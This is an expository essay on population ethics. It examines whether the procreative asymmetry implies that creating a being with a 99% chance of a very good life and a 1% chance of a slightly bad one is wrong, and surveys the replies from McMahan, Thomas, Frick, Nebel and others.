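# The risky-creation objection to the procreative asymmetry

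## The procreative asymmetry and how risky lives are described

The procreative asymmetry is a view in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist and who they will be. It holds that we have a moral reason not to create someone whose life would be bad for them, but no moral reason to create someone merely because their life would be good for them. Many people accept both claims without having considered them together, and philosophers have spent nearly sixty years trying to explain how both could be true. One difficulty is that nobody who creates a person knows how that person's life will go. The risky-creation objection is that if a chance of a bad life counts against creating someone, and a chance of a good life doesn't count in favor, then it seems wrong to create a being who will almost certainly have a wonderful life but has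 a tiny chance of a mildly bad one.

### The two claims

Jeff McMahan (2009) argues in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* that if a life would be "worth not living", because its intrinsically bad states outweigh the good ones, that fact "provides a moral reason not to cause that person to exist". A life's being worth living, however, "does not, on its own, provide a moral reason" to create the person who would live it. He adds that there is no general moral reason against creating such a person either. McMahan (2024) restates the asymmetry in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* and makes this last point a separate claim, that creating someone with a life worth living is permissible, other things being equal. According to the risky-creation objection, anyone who holds the asymmetry must give up that permission.

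Jake Earl's *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2017) uses two cases to show why people find the two claims attractive. In the first, any child a couple conceived this year would have a genetic condition that made its life very short and filled it with little except intense pain. If nothing important were at stake for the couple or for anyone else, conceiving that child would seem plainly wrong. In the second, the child would have the sorts of joy and sorrow that add up to a worthwhile life, but the couple decide against having it, and again nothing important is at stake for anyone else. Most people think the couple have done nothing wrong. Earl grants that some readers do not share these intuitions, and that they are more likely to doubt the claim about good lives.

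The words "on its own" exclude effects on other people. A child may delight its grandparents or strain a family's finances, and these are good reasons for or against having it, but the asymmetry concerns only what life would be like for the child.

Philosophers disagree about how much the claim about good lives denies. Earl takes it to be about reasons that can ground an obligation, so on his reading it might still be praiseworthy to create a happy person. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, likewise speaks of moral requirements. Ralf Bader, in *The asymmetry*, goes further and denies that a good life supplies even a pro tanto reason to create it, meaning a reason with some weight that other reasons can outweigh. The difference matters when creating someone is risky. If a good life supplied even a modest pro tanto reason, a 99% chance of a very good life would provide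 some reason to weigh against a 1% chance of a slightly bad one. On Bader's reading, it provides no such reason.

### Where the view came from

The idea goes back to Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), which answers a stock objection to utilitarianism, the theory that morality is a matter of promoting happiness. The objection is that utilitarians must think we are obliged to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson replied that every utilitarian duty has to be a duty on someone's account, and that a happy child is not happier *as a result of being born*, since the child has no earlier or alternative condition to compare its happiness with. He imagined a king who tells his subjects, the Fervians, that their general happiness is about to rise, and then reveals that a city of extremely happy Martians is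 joining the kingdom. The average goes up, but no Fervian is happier than before. Narveson thought that anyone who argues for having children because it raises the general happiness commits the same fallacy.

Narveson then argued that we do have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable, though he admitted that this would look peculiar after what he had just said. He explained that we keep a duty to relieve suffering if nobody is suffering or if we help someone who is, and we break it only if there is an actual sufferer whom we have failed. Parents who knowingly have a child with a painful hereditary disease create such a sufferer, but when a couple decline to have a happy child, there is nobody whom they have failed to make happy. Decades later, Narveson said his main point was that utilitarians are committed to making people happy and not to making happy people.

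McMahan (1981) named the pair of claims "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review essay on a volume containing a later version of Narveson's theory. He objected that if conceiving a child cannot affect that child for better or worse, as Narveson held, then Narveson could account for the claim about good lives but not the claim about bad ones. McMahan originally wrote that a good life gives "no (or only a relatively weak)" moral reason to create it, which is slightly looser than the wording philosophers now use. By 2009 he had dropped the parenthesis, but he still thought the view was intuitively compelling and extraordinarily hard to justify.

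### The welfare scale

To talk about risk we need numbers for how well lives go. Let a person's welfare be the value of their whole life for them, taking the good and the bad together. A good life lies above zero, a bad life lies below zero, and zero itself is the neutral level, at which the goods and bads in a life balance. (How goods can offset bads within a life without also being reasons to create it is a puzzle of its own.)

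Campbell Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, draws a comparison with temperature. The Celsius scale has its zero only because somebody chose the freezing point of water, so it makes no sense to call one day twice as hot as another on that scale. But if the neutral level for lives is a genuine zero, a life at +100 is a hundred times as far above neutral as a life at −1 is below it, and there is a definite sense in which one life is very good and the other only slightly bad.

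Brown uses an example to show that the balance is harder to define than it looks. Some philosophers hold that pain is worse than pleasure is good. If a unit of pain counts double, a life with *x* units of pleasure and *y* of pain has value *x* − 2*y*. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then has value −4, and a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain has value −3. If we called a life good whenever it contained more pleasure than pain, the first life would be good and the second bad, even though the first is worse. We therefore have to compare the worth of the goods and bads, and Brown doubts that we can do this without already knowing which lives are good. One alternative is to call a life good if it is better than an "empty" life, such as that of someone in a permanent coma who feels neither pleasure nor pain.

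How to measure neutrality in practice is no more settled. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) considers where neutrality falls on the 0 to 10 survey scale. The midpoint has a rationale, since someone at 5 is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with life, but it is arguably too high, because everyone below it would then count as having a bad life. Zero is too low, because then no life could be bad, not even one of constant agony. Any choice in between is arguably ad hoc. The risky-creation objection does not depend on the answer, because it stipulates the welfare levels. But on a scale that runs to +100, a life at −1 is so close to neutral that no existing survey could reliably distinguish it from a life at +1.

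Someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing, not even a neutral one, which raises a worry about calling a life bad *for* the person who lives it. John Broome, whose argument Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) discuss in *The Value of Existence*, denies that living can be better for a person than never having lived. If it were better, he reasons, never living would have been worse for her, but then she would not have existed for it to be worse for. The same reasoning would show that living can never be worse for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that "better for" relates two states of affairs to a person, and that this relation can hold as long as the person in fact exists. It does not follow that the relation would still have held if she had never existed. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, also reject the attempt to rule out such comparisons on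 metaphysical grounds. Either of two accounts can support the claim that some lives are bad for the people who live them without settling this dispute. McMahan, who sides with Broome on the comparison, points out that a life can be bad for someone without being *worse* for them than an alternative, because its bads outweigh its goods and there is a person who undergoes them. Bader explains bad lives without appeal to non-existence, in terms of lives that are better the shorter they are.

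### Lotteries over lives

A lottery over lives is a list of the ways a life might turn out, with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. Its expected welfare is the sum of each possible welfare level multiplied by its probability. If the possible levels are *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the expected welfare is *p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + …

The example that matters most for the objection comes from Teruji Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. Someone can create a person, Eve, whose welfare depends on the toss of a coin. If it lands heads or tails, Eve's life will be at +100. If it lands on its edge, her life will be at −1. It will help to have a definite probability in place of the coin's edge, so let the standard case be a 99% chance of a life at +100 and a 1% chance of a life at −1. The expected welfare is

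0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1 = 98.99.

The case is deliberately simplified so that the probabilities are known, the choice affects nobody else, and the same individual exists whatever the outcome. However, that individual's life will be at either +100 or −1, never at 98.99, which is the lottery's expected value.

Thomas enters a dash rather than a number for the option of creating no one. If we wrote 0 instead, and treated the gap between 0 and 98.99 as a benefit that we ought to confer, we would have a reason to create Eve, and any other possible person whose expected welfare was positive. This would contradict the claim about good lives.

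We can judge a lottery of this kind ex ante, by the prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by the outcome that occurs. Suppose someone creates a being in the standard case and the 1% chance comes up. Judged ex post, there is now a person with a bad life who need not have existed. But the prospect the creator chose was worth 98.99 ex ante, and later bad luck doesn't change that.

Ex post judgement can also be used before acting. One judges each possible outcome as if it had already happened, then weights those judgements by their probabilities. Whether one averages or judges first can change the conclusion. Averaging first can give a large positive number despite a small chance of a life at −1, whereas judging first gives that life its own adverse verdict.

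### What the asymmetry leaves open

The asymmetry, as philosophers usually state it, does not determine which of these we should do. Thomas formulates it for people who would "certainly" have bad lives or "certainly" have good ones, and remarks that it offers no guidance to someone who cannot be sure what an act will lead to, which in his view is everyone, all the time. Utilitarians who aim to maximise total welfare avoid this problem because they can maximise expected total welfare instead.

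Other formulations mention what the creator can know, but they do little more to settle risky cases. Narveson's duty applies to parents who know, or can reasonably predict, that their child would be miserable. Frick, in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, writes of lives that will "foreseeably" be worth living or not. In the standard case, a good life is overwhelmingly likely, but the creator also accurately foresees a 1% chance of a bad one. We can call this a life that will foreseeably be worth living, but then we have decided how much risk the word "foreseeably" allows. Similarly, McMahan explains why procreation is usually permissible by appealing to a "reasonable expectation" that the goods in a life will significantly outweigh the bads. That may well be the right thing to say about risk, but it adds to the two claims he began with.

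The asymmetry needs some addition to cover the standard case, because the life in that case is neither certainly good nor certainly bad. One could treat a risky life the same as a certain life at the same expected welfare, in which case creating the being is permissible. Or one could count the reason each possible outcome would give if it were certain, scaled down by its probability, in which case there is a small reason against creating the being and none in favour. Both principles fit the asymmetry for every life whose quality is certain, but they differ on the standard case.

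## The objection and the theories that produce it

Creating the being in the standard case looks wrong if we weight the reason each outcome provides by its probability. The full argument has four premises.

1. The 1% chance of a bad life is a reason against creating the being.
2. The 99% chance of a good life is no reason for creating it.
3. Nothing else about the life offsets the reason against creating it.
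4. If there is a reason against an act that nothing offsets, and no reason for the act, then the act is wrong.

We have stipulated that the creation affects nobody else, so it follows that creating the being is wrong. This conclusion is hard to believe. If it is false, at least one of the premises is false too, and we need to ask whether someone who holds the asymmetry can reject a premise without giving up the asymmetry.

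The asymmetry itself concerns lives whose quality is certain, so neither of the first two premises is quite the same claim. Premise 2 is close to it, because if a life that is sure to be good gives no reason to create it, it's hard to see how a mere chance of that life could give one. Premise 1 assumes that a reason against an outcome weakens as the outcome becomes less likely but doesn't vanish. We treat many risks this way. Magnusson (2022), in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*, imagines a button with a one-in-ten-billion chance of giving an unsuspecting victim a major electric shock. If there is no good reason to press the button, there is still a strong presumption against pressing it. Beckstead (2013), in a doctoral dissertation on the long-term future, claims more generally that any act that could turn out badly, and could not turn out well, must be bad in expectation. His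 example is a button that might cause someone a painful disability and at best leaves things as they are.

The comparison with buttons is imperfect, however. If pressing the button does no harm, nothing happens, but if the risky creation goes well, there is a person with a wonderful life. The asymmetry, as usually stated, implies only that this person's happiness was no reason to create them. Premise 3 adds the claim that their happiness can do no more to justify the risk than an outcome in which nothing happens.

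The replies differ in which premise they reject. One can deny premise 1 by holding that the creator should judge the whole prospect by its expected welfare. A small chance of a bad life is then not a separate reason against a prospect that is good overall. One can instead deny premise 2 and give good lives some weight. McMahan moves toward this view when he concludes that the moral difference between harming and benefiting supports only a weaker asymmetry, on which there is a reason to create lives worth living. Those who reject the asymmetry altogether also deny premise 2.

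Someone who denies premise 3 says that the good outcome can offset the bad one without being a reason to create anyone. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, makes a similar claim about whole populations, and denies that adding something neutral to something bad always leaves a bad total. Premise 4 is also open to challenge. Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, describes nearly the same case and denies that an act must be wrong if it might be worse for someone and is certain not to be better for anyone. Finally, one can accept all four premises and conclude that the creation is wrong.

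Weakening premise 4, so that an act is wrong only if the reason against it has some minimum strength, doesn't bring back the ordinary view of the case. So slight a reason might then not make the act wrong, but the creator would still have a reason not to create a being with superb prospects, and no reason to create it.

### The Harm Minimization View

A defender of the asymmetry might suspect that only its critics would put these premises together. But we can derive the same verdict from a theory that its proponents developed to accommodate the asymmetry. Thomas describes the Harm Minimization View, which he traces to a 1982 paper by Michael McDermott, as the best known existing approach. In its basic form it covers choices without uncertainty, and it has three steps:

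- The harm to a person under an option is the largest amount by which that person could have been better off if the agent had chosen another option.
- The total harm of the option is the sum of the harms to the people who exist under it.
- The agent ought to choose the option with the least total harm.

Two details of the calculation produce the asymmetry. First, non-existence counts as zero, at least formally, so someone with a life at −1 who need not have existed has suffered one unit of harm. Second, the total includes only harms to people who exist under the option in question. If a creator declines to create Eve, whose life would have been at +1, she is not counted and the total harm is zero. Creating her also harms nobody. The creator therefore must not create a life at −1 but may choose whether to create a life at +1.

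The obvious way to extend the theory to risky choices is to minimise expected harm, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, with good outcomes counted as zero. Thomas tests this extension on Eve's coin toss (his Case 4), the source of the standard case. If the coin lands heads or tails, she suffers no harm, because no available alternative would have given her more than 100. If it lands on its edge, her life is at −1 and she suffers one unit of harm, because non-existence would have given her zero. If the probability of the edge is *e*, the expected harm of creating her is *e* × 1, which is greater than zero however small *e* is. Creating no one involves no harm, so the extended theory forbids creating Eve.

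In the standard case the expected harm is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01,

against 0 for creating no one. The verdict is the same.

McDermott himself suggested measuring the harm in each outcome against the welfare the person could have expected under the alternative, rather than the welfare the alternative would have given her in that outcome. This makes no difference here, because Eve's expected welfare if nobody creates her is still a formal zero, so she is still one unit worse off when the coin lands on its edge. Christopher Meacham, another defender of the view, seems instead to compare the options' expected welfare. This avoids the verdict by rejecting premise 1.

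The Harm Minimization View also has problems unrelated to risk. Thomas borrows an example from Jacob Ross with three options. We can leave Adam at 10 and not create Eve, have both of them at 20, or have Adam at −200 and Eve at 100. The second option looks clearly best. But it contains 80 units of harm, since Eve could have had 100, whereas the first contains only 10, since Adam could have had 20. The third contains 220. The view therefore implies that we should choose the first option, although both Adam and Eve could have had good lives at 20. A view with this result may well be the wrong theory of the asymmetry. Someone who holds the asymmetry but is not committed to this view could hope that its verdict on risky creation results from the same fault.

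I don't think this hope survives.

Beckstead reaches the same verdict without measuring harm. He considers what he calls strict asymmetric views, on which we ignore the interests of possible extra people if their lives would be good but count those interests if their lives would be bad. On such a view, creating a child can be bad but cannot be good, so it is bad in expectation. This reasoning does not depend on the details that cause trouble in Ross's example.

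### Two features that make the verdict hard to believe

The table applies the expected-harm rule to four prospects, each in a straight choice against creating no one.

| Prospect | Expected welfare | Expected harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of +100, 1% chance of −1 | 98.99 | 0.01 | Wrong |
| 99% chance of +1,000,000, 1% chance of −1 | 989,999.99 | 0.01 | Wrong |
| Certain life at −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | Wrong |
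| Certain life at +1 | 1 | 0 | Permissible |

Raising the value of the good outcome from 100 to a million does not weaken the case against creating the person. That case remains exactly as strong as the case against creating someone who is certain to have a life a hundredth of a unit below neutral. Making the bad outcome less likely reduces the expected harm, but some remains unless the creator can rule that outcome out. Even Bader, who defends the asymmetry, calls it "unpalatable" that any non-zero probability of a miserable life should generate an overall reason against creating it.

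The last row is at least as awkward. A creator may bring about a life certain to be at +1, barely better than neutral, but must not bring about one with a 99% chance of being a hundred times better. It's hard to imagine a parent who cared about a child finding the first prospect acceptable but not the second.

The two prospects have to be compared through the option of creating no one, because the Harm Minimization View ranks them differently when they are compared directly. Suppose Eve will exist either way, and the only choice is between a certain life at +1 and the standard lottery. If she gets the certain life, there is a 99% chance that she could have had 99 units more, an expected harm of 98.01. If she gets the lottery, there is a 1% chance that she ends up 2 units below the certain life, an expected harm of 0.02. So the creator ought to choose the lottery over the certain life, and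 creating no one over the lottery, yet may choose the certain life over creating no one. Thomas recognises that "ought to choose" is not transitive on this view, and he doesn't regard that alone as a strong objection, since such failures seem common in non-consequentialist theories. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why a certain life at +1 should be permissible when the much better lottery is not.

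Strict asymmetric views do worse in the direct comparison. Beckstead imagines a mother who can give her child either a guaranteed neutral life or a gamble with a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living. If we ignore the flourishing because the child is an "extra" person, the gamble has a downside and no upside, so the neutral life is the better choice. Beckstead finds it intuitively clear that the gamble is much better. In a variant of his case, a different child would exist in each possible outcome. The Harm Minimization View then loses the advantage it had with Eve. No child who gets the neutral life could have had a flourishing one, so the neutral option harms nobody, and the view recommends it over the gamble.

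### From one case to every birth

The argument applies to any chance of a bad outcome, not only a 1% chance. Every human child has some chance of a life that is bad overall, and no parent can remove it. If any such chance makes it wrong to create a child when nothing outside the child's life counts in favour of doing so, then in those cases it is wrong even for devoted, prosperous parents to have a healthy child. Thomas therefore calls this result a "radical" form of antinatalism, the view that having children is always or almost always wrong.

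The Harm Minimization View does not forbid every actual birth, because real births also affect other people. Suppose that each member of a couple would be 5 units better off with a child, and that the child's prospects are those of the standard case. On this view, remaining childless involves 10 units of harm to the couple, while having the child involves an expected harm of 0.01, so the couple ought to have the child. In many families, the benefits to parents would easily be large enough to justify a birth.

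It does imply that every birth needs a justification from outside the child's life. Beckstead grants that this position is consistent but finds it disturbing. Parents would have to admit that having the child is a bad choice as far as the child's welfare is concerned, and that they are doing it because they find it fulfilling. According to common sense, he says, people may ordinarily have a child if they can be reasonably confident that the child will have a good life, can fulfil their duties to it, and do not neglect obligations they already have. They don't also need to show that they will gain enough from the birth to make up for the chance that the child's life goes badly. A couple who would be equally content with or without a child may have no outside benefit to appeal to.

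### Why the bad outcome is mild, and how antinatalists use risk

The standard case would be a poor test of the asymmetry if the bad life were terrible. If we replace −1 with −10,000, the expected welfare falls to 99 − 100 = −1, and even a utilitarian who maximises expected welfare would refuse to create the being. At −5,000 the expected welfare is +49, but many people would still refuse, because they think we should take special care to avoid catastrophe. Their refusal would be weak evidence for the asymmetry, since someone who thought that good lives give strong reasons to create them could refuse for the same reason. When the bad life is at −1, caution about catastrophe gives almost no reason to refuse.

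For the same reason, we should picture the life at −1 as slightly disappointing throughout. A life could also total −1 if great joys almost balanced appalling suffering, but then horror at the suffering might affect our judgement of the case.

Antinatalists who argue from risk usually have appalling suffering in mind. David Benatar, the best-known of them, has his own asymmetry argument, but he also offers a risk argument for people who doubt that all lives are very bad. In a passage that Magnusson quotes, he points out that any child might be tortured, paralysed or murdered, and compares procreation to Russian roulette with the gun aimed at one's offspring. Benatar uses the risk to condemn procreation, whereas the risky-creation objection starts from the judgement that creating a being in the standard case is permissible and uses that judgement to test the procreative asymmetry.

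Magnusson treats risk-based arguments as independent of Benatar's other arguments and finds that they all share a structure. Each starts with a principle about when it is wrong to impose a risk of harm, adds that procreation imposes such a risk, and concludes that procreation is wrong. The difficulty is finding a plausible principle that implies all procreation is wrong. The example of Russian roulette suggests that we must not impose a *highly probable* risk of catastrophic harm on people without their consent, where a harm is catastrophic if it would make us question whether a life containing it could be worthwhile. Magnusson finds this plausible enough, but most children do not face a risk that high, so the principle rules out only some procreation. Benatar replies that as many as one in two men and one in three women will develop cancer. Magnusson answers that a life can contain cancer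 and still be well worth living.

A stricter principle forbids imposing any risk of catastrophic harm, however small. Magnusson attributes this to Matti Häyry, who argued in 2004 that not having a child has zero value for potential future individuals, that having one might have negative value, and that it is rational to avoid the possible negative outcome. This is maximin reasoning, which ranks options by their worst outcomes. John Rawls used it for people choosing their society's institutions without knowing how likely they were to end up in any position. Magnusson objects that prospective parents know more than this, since they can usually tell that a bad life is very unlikely. He adds that a ban on any risk of disaster would also rule out driving, flying and invasive surgery. Häyry returned to the argument in *Children into this world?* (BMJ, 2022), where he says that uncertainty is an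 especially good reason not to have children when would-be parents have reasonable doubts about the child's quality of life, and that extending the point to everyone requires contested assumptions.

Häyry's reasoning would also rule out creation in the standard case, since −1 is below zero. But it relies on a rule about risk that someone could accept without holding the asymmetry. A person might think there are strong reasons to create good lives and still insist on avoiding the worst outcome.

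The principle that Magnusson considers most promising forbids imposing a risk of catastrophic harm on someone without consent unless this is necessary to advance their essential interests, such as survival or freedom from extreme pain. It permits dangerous surgery on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, but not procreation, because a child who never exists has no interests that could suffer. Magnusson leaves the principle open to counterexamples and describes parents who put a gifted daughter through demanding musical training that might leave her miserable or might make her a happy and successful pianist. If they may do this, a large but inessential benefit can sometimes justify a serious risk.

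This principle comes closest to the risky-creation objection, because under both, the prospect of a good life can't justify the risk of a bad one. In the objection, this follows from premises 2 and 3, and it holds for a mildly bad life as well as a catastrophic one. Anyone who thinks the musical parents act permissibly has some reason to doubt premise 3. However, the daughter already exists and could be better or worse off than she would otherwise have been, which isn't true of a being nobody has yet created.

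Other risk-based arguments don't require a bad life. Vance, in *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, imagines a world in which everyone dies at 40. A biohacker releases a virus that adds 80 years to the average life, knowing that it will also cause something horrific, such as a debilitating disease, for a quarter of the people it infects. Vance thinks this is wrong even if nearly all the victims still benefit overall, and he argues that parents do something similar. He estimates that at least 25% of children born in the United States will suffer something truly horrific. This estimate depends heavily on whether all severe physical domestic violence counts as truly horrific, because that is the largest single entry on his list, at 29%. Vance concludes that many lives are worth living but "not worth initiating".

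Vance objects to creating people because their lives contain severe harms, even though those lives may well be above zero on the welfare scale. In the standard case, the being has a 1% chance of a life that falls below zero without containing any severe harm. Someone could therefore accept Vance's argument about severe harms and still agree that creating this being is permissible.

In *Dicing with life*, Narayanan (2026) defends a risk argument with three premises: almost all procreation imposes a significant risk on the person it creates, that person has not consented to the risk, and there is no sufficiently compelling moral or practical reason to impose it. One objection Narayanan tries to answer is that the risk is acceptable because the child will very probably have a good life. Most people would say this about the standard case, where the probability of a good life is 99% and the worst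 outcome is a life just below neutral. It is harder for someone who holds the asymmetry to say this, because they must do so without treating the good life as a reason to create the being.

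## Whether a good outcome can offset a bad one without being a reason to create

Anyone who denies premise 3 but keeps the asymmetry must hold that some goods can offset bads without counting in favour of creating anyone. The asymmetry relies on such goods even when there is no risk, so appealing to them here need not be special pleading.

### Why the asymmetry needs cancelling

Suppose a child is certain to have a life with joys worth 110 units and pains worth 10, for a net value of +100. The pains count against creating the child. If the joys count for nothing, because they are no reason to create anyone, there are 10 units against having the child and none in favor. Every life contains some bad things, so there would be a presumption against having any child, however happy, as McMahan points out. Parents could rebut it only by citing benefits to themselves or other people, and procreation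 would be a "prima facie objectionable, essentially selfish activity". This contradicts the other part of the ordinary view, that there is no general reason against creating people with good lives.

McMahan responds by distinguishing two functions of goods. A good has a reason-giving function when it counts in favour of the act that would produce it. It has a cancelling function when it offsets some or all of a bad's force as a reason against the act. The asymmetry seems to presuppose that in procreation goods have only the cancelling function. In the example, 10 units of joy then cancel the 10 units of pain. The remaining 100 cancel nothing, and adding more would still give the parents no reason to have the child.

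Suppose the goods in a life neither give us a reason to create it nor cancel the bads in it. Then even a single bad counts against creating the life, however much good it contains, and only benefits to other people can make creating it permissible. McMahan finds this view implicit in several passages of Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been*, though Benatar rejects that reading.

A good might instead cancel only a bad smaller than itself, which is a position between the two extremes. McMahan thinks there is some case for this, because most people believe it is wrong to harm someone without consent as a means of giving them a benefit of the same size. If goods in procreation work the same way, creating a life is permissible only if the life is some distance above neutral. This discount makes little difference to the standard case, where the good life contributes 99 units when weighted by probability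 and the bad life 0.01. The good would be sufficient even if it took 9,900 units of good to cancel one unit of bad. The verdict on this case therefore depends on whether a good can cancel a bad that belongs to a different possible outcome.

### The charge that the combination is ad hoc

McMahan does not offer the distinction as a defence of the asymmetry. When we act on people who already exist, goods both give us reasons to act and offset bads. The benefit of a painful treatment, for example, is a reason to give it and also offsets the pain. On this distinction, goods in procreation still offset bads but give us no reason to create. McMahan calls this combination "strikingly ad hoc" and admits that he can't explain it. In a note he allows that the distinction may not be coherent, although he can't see how to make sense of the asymmetry without it.

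Frick answers with the analogy of a tennis professional who is considering a public match against an amateur. Losing would be extremely embarrassing, but winning would bring no glory, since everyone expects it. The professional will certainly lose some points. It would be a mistake to argue that each lost point is a reason not to play, that no won point is a reason to play, and that the professional therefore ought to stay at home. Only losing the match is embarrassing, and the won points prevent that, so they matter to the decision even though winning is no reason to play. In the same way, Frick says, the goods in a life can neutralise its bads although a good life is no reason to create anyone.

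The analogy shows that the combination is coherent. Frick argues that it also isn't arbitrary, because he derives it from an independent account, on which our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, rather than simply assuming it to support the asymmetry. His reply is therefore only as plausible as that account. The Effective Altruism Forum post *against conditional beneficence* argues that the account contains three conceptual errors, one of which is that Frick's contrast between "state-regarding" and "bearer-regarding" reasons treats two different distinctions as one.

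Another answer to the charge is that the same combination occurs outside procreation. Thomas draws a parallel with Joshua Gert, who argues in *Requiring and justifying* (2003) that reasons for action have two separate dimensions of strength. Requiring strength is a reason's power to make an act required, and justifying strength is its power to make an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Gert is concerned with rationality. In a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Brute Rationality*, he holds that however strong the justification for an act becomes, it never follows from this alone that one must perform it. For example, giving away most of one's savings for no reason would be irrational, but it is not irrational to give them to famine relief or to keep them.

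Thomas applies the distinction to a case with several people. We can leave Adam as the only person, with a good life, or also create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be bad, at −1. Only Abel would have a complaint, which may suggest that we ought to create no one else. Thomas finds it fairly plausible that Eve's and Cain's good lives could justify creating all three without requiring it. Whether one person's good life can make up for another's bad one is a further question, but the distinction also applies to a single risky life.

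An act is permissible if the justifying strength of the reasons for it is at least as great as the requiring strength of the reasons against it. Suppose a good life has justifying strength equal to its welfare but no requiring strength, while a bad life has requiring strength against its creation. Both strengths are scaled by probability. In the standard case, creating the being has 99 units of justification against 0.01 units of opposition, so it is permissible. Declining to create it is also permissible, because no requiring reason favours creation. Creating a life certain to have a welfare of −1 is wrong, because it has no justification and one unit of opposition. This account therefore preserves both the asymmetry and the ordinary verdict on the standard case.

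This partly answers McMahan's charge, since it shows that in other cases a reason can justify an act without requiring it. But it doesn't explain why benefits to existing people can require us to act, while a good life for a possible person can only justify acting. It is also hard to limit what a justifying reason can justify. Thomas suggests that if good lives can justify creating a bad one, perhaps they can also justify making people who exist anyway worse off, such as lowering Adam's wellbeing from 10 to 9 to add three people with good lives. Many who hold the asymmetry would resist that conclusion.

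Berker criticizes the distinction in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, arguing that we can't define a reason's weight by the conditions under which an act ends up required or permitted overall. Berker also argues that attempts to derive the two kinds of weight from theories of how reasons combine fail, partly because those theories imply wildly implausible conclusions about what to do. A defender of the asymmetry who relies on Gert therefore has to take a side in a general dispute about reasons.

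### From pains in a life to the chance of a bad life

So far the goods and bads have mostly belonged to one life that is certain to occur. The reply to the risky-creation objection also requires that goods in one possible outcome can offset bads in another, because the joys of the life at +100 and the disappointments of the life at −1 never occur together.

The argument for this further step is that if joys can cancel pains within a life, a 99% chance of joy should be able to cancel a 1% chance of pain. Full cancelling permits creating a life that is certain to contain 500 units of pain, provided it also contains 501 units of joy. It would be strange for the same view to forbid creating someone with a 1% chance of a life one unit below neutral. Bader says that a theory of the asymmetry has to explain how the possibility of a happy life can cancel, or weigh against, the possibility of a miserable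 one.

In a mixed life, however, the person who has the pains also has the joys, but in the lottery, a being that gets the bad life gets none of the joys that were supposed to make up for it. The figure of −1 already includes any joys in that being's own life. McMahan introduces cancelling as the creation of equivalent goods "within the life of the same person", and if the 1% chance comes up, nobody has created such goods.

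Some of McMahan's later work makes the difference look larger. He argues that a good enjoyed at 30 cannot compensate someone for an evil suffered in infancy, although the infant and the adult are the same individual. Hardly any memory, character or desire connects them, so the infant has at most a negligible interest in what happens at 30. Pleasures that come shortly before or after an infant's pains do normally compensate for them. If a good has to be this close to the sufferer to compensate, a good life that never happens is unlikely to do so.

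Even goods that do reach the sufferer may not be enough. Frick discusses an argument by Seana Shiffrin, who distinguishes two senses in which goods might compensate someone for a harm. They might leave the person better off overall, or they might make it morally unproblematic to impose the harm without the person's consent. Shiffrin thinks the first can hold without the second. In her example, a rich man drops gold cubes worth $5 million each on a neighbouring island whose people are already comfortable, and one cube breaks an islander's arm. The victim keeps the gold and admits to being better off, but Shiffrin still finds the act disturbing. She contrasts it with breaking an unconscious driver's arm to pull her from a car about to explode, where the injury prevents a greater harm. Having a child is more like dropping the gold, because a child who is never born suffers no harm.

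Unlike Shiffrin, Frick thinks the relevant difference is that the islanders could have given or refused consent if anyone had been able to ask them, whereas the unconscious driver could not. He imagines a distant doctor who can't contact a patient and amputates the patient's hand by remote control to save a leg. This seems wrong even though it prevents a greater harm, because the patient was capable of deciding. Nobody can consent to their own creation, so on this account procreation resembles rescuing the driver. He also distinguishes imposing a harm from exposing someone to it, as parents do when they send a child to a school where other children may bully it.

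If Frick is right about consent, his point also applies to the lottery, since the being in the standard case can't consent either. But the islander with the broken arm has $5 million as compensation, and a being whose life turns out at −1 still has nothing comparable.

However, we often accept risks whose victims get no compensation. Suppose a vaccine causes a bad reaction in a few children, some of whom would never have caught the disease. Those children are worse off, but the protection they were likely to receive can still justify vaccinating them. So a good possible outcome can offset a bad one without compensating the person who suffers it. But protection from disease is a strong reason to vaccinate, so the example doesn't show that a good can offset a bad outcome when it is no reason to act.

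To test whether a good outcome can offset a bad one without being a reason to create, we need a case in which success gives no reason to take the risk. Frick's tennis match becomes such a case if the professional has a 99% chance of winning and a 1% chance of losing. Winning would still bring no glory, and the professional would now face a small chance of humiliation. A professional with no other reason to play would do better to stay at home. The analogy that supports cancelling within a life therefore seems to count against cancelling across outcomes.

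A defender of the asymmetry can reply that if a good outcome offsets a bad one because of its value, the analogy with the match fails, since winning is worth nothing to the professional but a life at +100 is worth a great deal to whoever lives it. This reply seems fair, but it implies that the value of a good life can justify a risk to the person created without giving anyone a reason to create them. Someone who found that combination ad hoc within a single life will have the same objection here.

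### How a bad life could be worse than non-existence and a good life no better

Nebel instead asks what existence is worth to the person who exists. According to symmetric comparativism, a good life is better for a person than not existing and a bad life is worse. This makes it hard to explain why we have no reason to create good lives, since we normally have some reason to do what is better for the only person affected. According to noncomparativism, no life is better or worse for a person than not existing. But then it is hard to explain how we harm someone by creating them if their life will be one of unrelieved suffering.

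Nebel explores a third view, asymmetric comparativism, on which a bad life is worse for a person than non-existence but a good life is not better. On this view, a good life and non-existence are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. If a life at +100 were exactly as good as non-existence, a life at +101 would be better than non-existence, which would contradict the view. When two things are incommensurable, a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other.

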